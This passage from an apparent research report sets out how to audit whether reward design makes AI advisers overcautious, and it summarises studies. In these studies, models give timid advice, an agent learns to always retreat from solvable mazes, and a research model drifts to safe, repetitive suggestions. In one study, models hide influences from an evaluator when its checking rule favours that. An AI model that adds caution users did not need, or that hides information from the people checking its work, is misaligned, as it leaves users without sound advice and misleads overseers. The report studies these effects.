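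*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured results as well as novelty. An AI researcher chose experiments for eight machine learning problems, and a separate AI system, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. The study tested 20 models and compared them with the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts. To reach a given score, the best expert attempts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

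Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model classify 540 of the AI researchers' final entries. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human entries, of which 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one. With 40 hours on one processor, combining known methods may be the best strategy, so the lack of new components is not necessarily a sign of timidity.

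*TasteVal* shows why an auditor should give people the same task before deciding that an adviser's proposals are too conventional. It doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding success, because its scores were continuous and it compared finished models whose training differed in many ways.

### Step 4: change only the user's wealth

The auditor can ask the shop owner's question several times, changing only the owner's wealth. The prompt should state each option's chance of success. Otherwise an adviser might reasonably assume that a richer owner would run a better launch, and even an adviser trained on a match reward would respond to that higher chance of success.

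If the adviser recommends the contract when the owner has $20,000 and the launch when the owner has $100,000, the adviser's caution is responding to the owner's wealth. If the adviser recommends the present plan at both levels, the owner's wealth can't justify the caution. Recommending the contract at both levels is ambiguous, because some people dislike risk more than logarithmic utility implies. Raising the owner's wealth to $1 million should resolve the ambiguity, since a $5,000 loss would then hardly matter.

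An adviser can fail this test by ignoring wealth. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four GPT models 1,000 invented client profiles in which characteristics such as age, income and savings varied almost independently. Each model built portfolios from 20 investment products, and they fitted simpler statistical models to see which characteristics best predicted its choices.

The client's stated tolerance for risk accounted for 57–88% of the predictive weight in most of the models, while income accounted for very little. GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly. The study didn't vary the reward, so it can't show whether rewarding success caused this pattern. A shortcut learned from ordinary financial writing could also produce it. If an adviser gives rich and poor owners the same cautious advice, the auditor should check whether the advice changes with other facts about them before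 concluding that the reward is the cause.

The prompts should also keep the client's stated attitude to risk constant. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied 800 real US households that had answered the same question about risk in 2007 and 2009. They asked seven models how much of each household's financial assets should be in stocks, changing only the household's answer to that question.

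The recommended share moved by 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The repeats show how much of the movement is chance, and an audit of wealth needs the same control.

In another test, clients stated their willingness to take risks on a scale from 0 to 10. When the stated willingness was 0, two of the models recommended no stocks for any of 100 clients, whatever their age, wealth or time horizon. The models may only have been doing what the clients asked, even though the advice looks timid.

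Correcting for an unreliable answer can create a new problem. When Bakshi and colleagues warned the models that the answer was noisy, the average recommendation for clients unwilling to take any risk rose from 4% stocks to 22%. Asking the client one clarifying question worked better in a scripted test, cutting the swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client corrected a mistaken answer. The reward was the same throughout, so this study doesn't isolate its effect either.

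Advice can also respond sensibly to circumstances in some ways but not in others. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, and 952 gave usable responses. The researchers had GPT-5.2 answer these requests for simulated people at each age, then used a model of earnings, jobs and markets to estimate what would happen if those simulated people followed the advice for life.

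The advice was often bolder than what the respondents actually did. It put almost everyone into the stock market, mostly through diversified funds, and reduced the share in stocks after age 45. It also led nearly all the simulated people to save more than $10,000 by age 30. But it led retired people to spend too little of their savings, and people who lost their jobs to cut spending sharply even when they had enough money to avoid it.

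Some of this excess caution came from how people asked. A more structured prompt, with full details of the person's finances, made spending smoother. Choukhmane and colleagues studied advice from a widely used system and didn't compare rewards, so their results don't show how a success reward would change that advice. They also point out that general-purpose language models aren't optimised to improve household finances.

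### Step 5: change only the reward

The first four steps can show that an adviser is too cautious, but not why. To find the cause, the auditor has to change the reward and keep everything else the same.

The easiest version of the test needs no training if the adviser already estimates the chances and results of each option. The auditor keeps the estimates and changes only the rule that picks the recommendation. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) did this with a model whose predictions could affect the outcomes. Choosing the most accurate prediction could lead to too much or too little care. The same model gave different results with a rule that chose the prediction most likely to bring about a good outcome. If a new rule makes the adviser recommend the launch, its estimates were adequate and the old rule was the problem.

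#### Describing the reward in the prompt

Another easy test is to tell the adviser how it will be scored, and vary the scoring rule between prompts. One prompt could offer 1 point for a success, and another 1 point for every $1,000 the owner gains. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) provides a template from question answering, where only the stated penalty for a wrong answer changes between prompts.

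The auditor should also state the same incentive in several ways. For example, one prompt in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) scores a right answer 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −3. Another scores them 1, 0.75 and 0. Adding 3 to each score in the first prompt and dividing by 4 gives the scores in the second, so in both cases the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. An adviser that treats such prompts differently is responding to something besides the incentive.

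Language models often fail to work out what a described reward implies. In a second experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues had five models choose between reports after telling them how the evaluator would decide what to check. As the checking rule changed, the models switched almost completely between hiding influences and reporting them truthfully if the prompt listed each report's expected score, but they adapted much less if it described only the rule.

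This experiment isolates the effect of an incentive, because the available reports stayed the same. But the incentive rewarded accurate explanations, not successful recommendations, and was introduced in a prompt instead of through training. A longer experiment with repeated feedback shifted behaviour in the same direction, though less sharply.

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) found that adding a charge for outside help made several models ask for it more often. In separate tests, the models compared stated numbers accurately. Using a simple rule outside the model to choose the action with the higher expected score gained 0.180 to 0.273 points per question across eight models. Including the scores in the prompt also changed the models' own answers.

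If advice stays the same when the prompt describes a new reward, the adviser may not have worked out what the new reward favours. Training on that reward could still change its behaviour, because training works even if the adviser doesn't understand the reward. If the advice does change, the auditor has to rule out the possibility that the extra wording in the prompt caused the change.

#### Training on different rewards

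The most direct test is to train two copies of the adviser, one on a match reward and the other on a value reward, with the same users, options and amount of training. If only the copy trained on the match reward stops recommending the launch, that reward is the likely cause. If both stop, the auditor should look for another explanation, such as poor forecasts or habits from earlier training.

Even this test can mislead, because a training algorithm doesn't always produce the behaviour that earns the most reward. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to find its way through mazes. It could try to reach a goal or retreat to a safe square much easier to reach. Reaching the goal earned 1, hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0, and retreating earned a reward c between 0 and 1. An agent that maximised its average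 reward would try for the goal whenever its chance of success was above c.

With one standard algorithm and c = 0.1, the network almost stopped retreating. At 0.2 it kept solving some mazes but soon stopped improving. At 0.3 and above it quickly learned to retreat every time, although every maze had a solution. Arora and colleagues explain that the training signal shrinks as one behaviour takes over. Once the network nearly always retreats, the signal is too weak to get it trying mazes again, even if trying would earn more reward.

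They replaced the usual objective with

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error),

which keeps the signal strong when failures or retreats dominate. They also used this objective to train language models that could decline to answer mathematics problems. On problems from the AIME competition, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, and successes fell by only 3.1 percentage points compared with training that gave no credit for declining.

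The maze experiment isolates the effect of a reward on caution, but its agent acts for itself rather than advising someone. It also rewards retreating directly, whereas a match reward favors promises that are easy to keep. In the mathematics experiment, each value of c came with its own instruction, such as to be careful and avoid guessing, so the wording changed along with the reward.

An auditor who trains two advisers should repeat the comparison with several random starting points and reward sizes. In a single run, an adviser might settle on safe advice because of the training algorithm, and the auditor would wrongly blame the reward.

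### The nearest training experiments

No published experiment appears to train an adviser on a match reward, let it choose what to recommend, and compare it with the same adviser trained on value. Caddie and the tax adviser learned from success, but neither could choose an easier goal. Hudson varied the incentive in an artificial world, but for a forecaster rather than an adviser.

The closest evidence comes from Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. They trained a language model to suggest improvements to two machine learning programs. An automated system turned each suggestion into code and ran it. For one program, the reward was the modified program's accuracy on mathematics problems. For the other, which trained a small language model, the reward was 1 divided by the final prediction error. Suggestions that failed to run earned 0.

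The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 for the first program and from 0.194 to 0.246 for the second, but the best suggestion in each round did not clearly improve. For the second program, the model increasingly repeated two simple ideas, which made up 51 of 128 suggestions at the start and 119 of 128 near the end. Suggestions that followed longer reasoning were more likely to fail to run, and the model's reasoning grew shorter during training.

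This looks like a drift towards safe advice, which the size of the rewards may explain. The second program, left unchanged, had an error of 3.255, which gave a reward of 0.307. In a separate search, Claude Opus 4.5 found a set of changes that cut the error to 3.141, which would give 0.318. A suggestion that good would have to run about 96.5% of the time to match the average reward of one that changed nothing and always ran. So although the reward rose as the error fell, most of it depended on whether the code ran at all.

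A failed run wastes some computing time, but the researcher still has the original program. Scoring a failure as 0, when the unchanged program scores 0.307, greatly exaggerates the harm. Rewarding improvement over the unchanged program, with a small penalty for failed runs, would come closer to measuring the value a suggestion adds. Even then, the average wouldn't fully capture what researchers want, because they can try many suggestions and keep the best. Si and colleagues note that in scientific discovery, one breakthrough matters more than many safe ideas.

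Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding success, because it had no comparison model trained on a different reward, and reinforcement learning often reduces variety in other tasks too. They briefly tried penalising similar suggestions but stopped when they saw no clear early gains.

Training on results can also produce more useful ideas. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trained a small model to suggest ideas to a separate coding agent. The small model's best-of-three score was 63.1, higher than a much stronger model's score with instructions alone. The mix of ideas changed during training, but categories such as data preparation and model training don't show whether an idea was safe or ambitious.

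*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) instead rewarded a model for ideas that scored high on a learned measure of likely impact. Three AI judges consistently preferred its ideas to those of the original model and of a version trained only on examples. The judges assessed likely impact without observing results, so the model may have learned only to write ideas that sound important.
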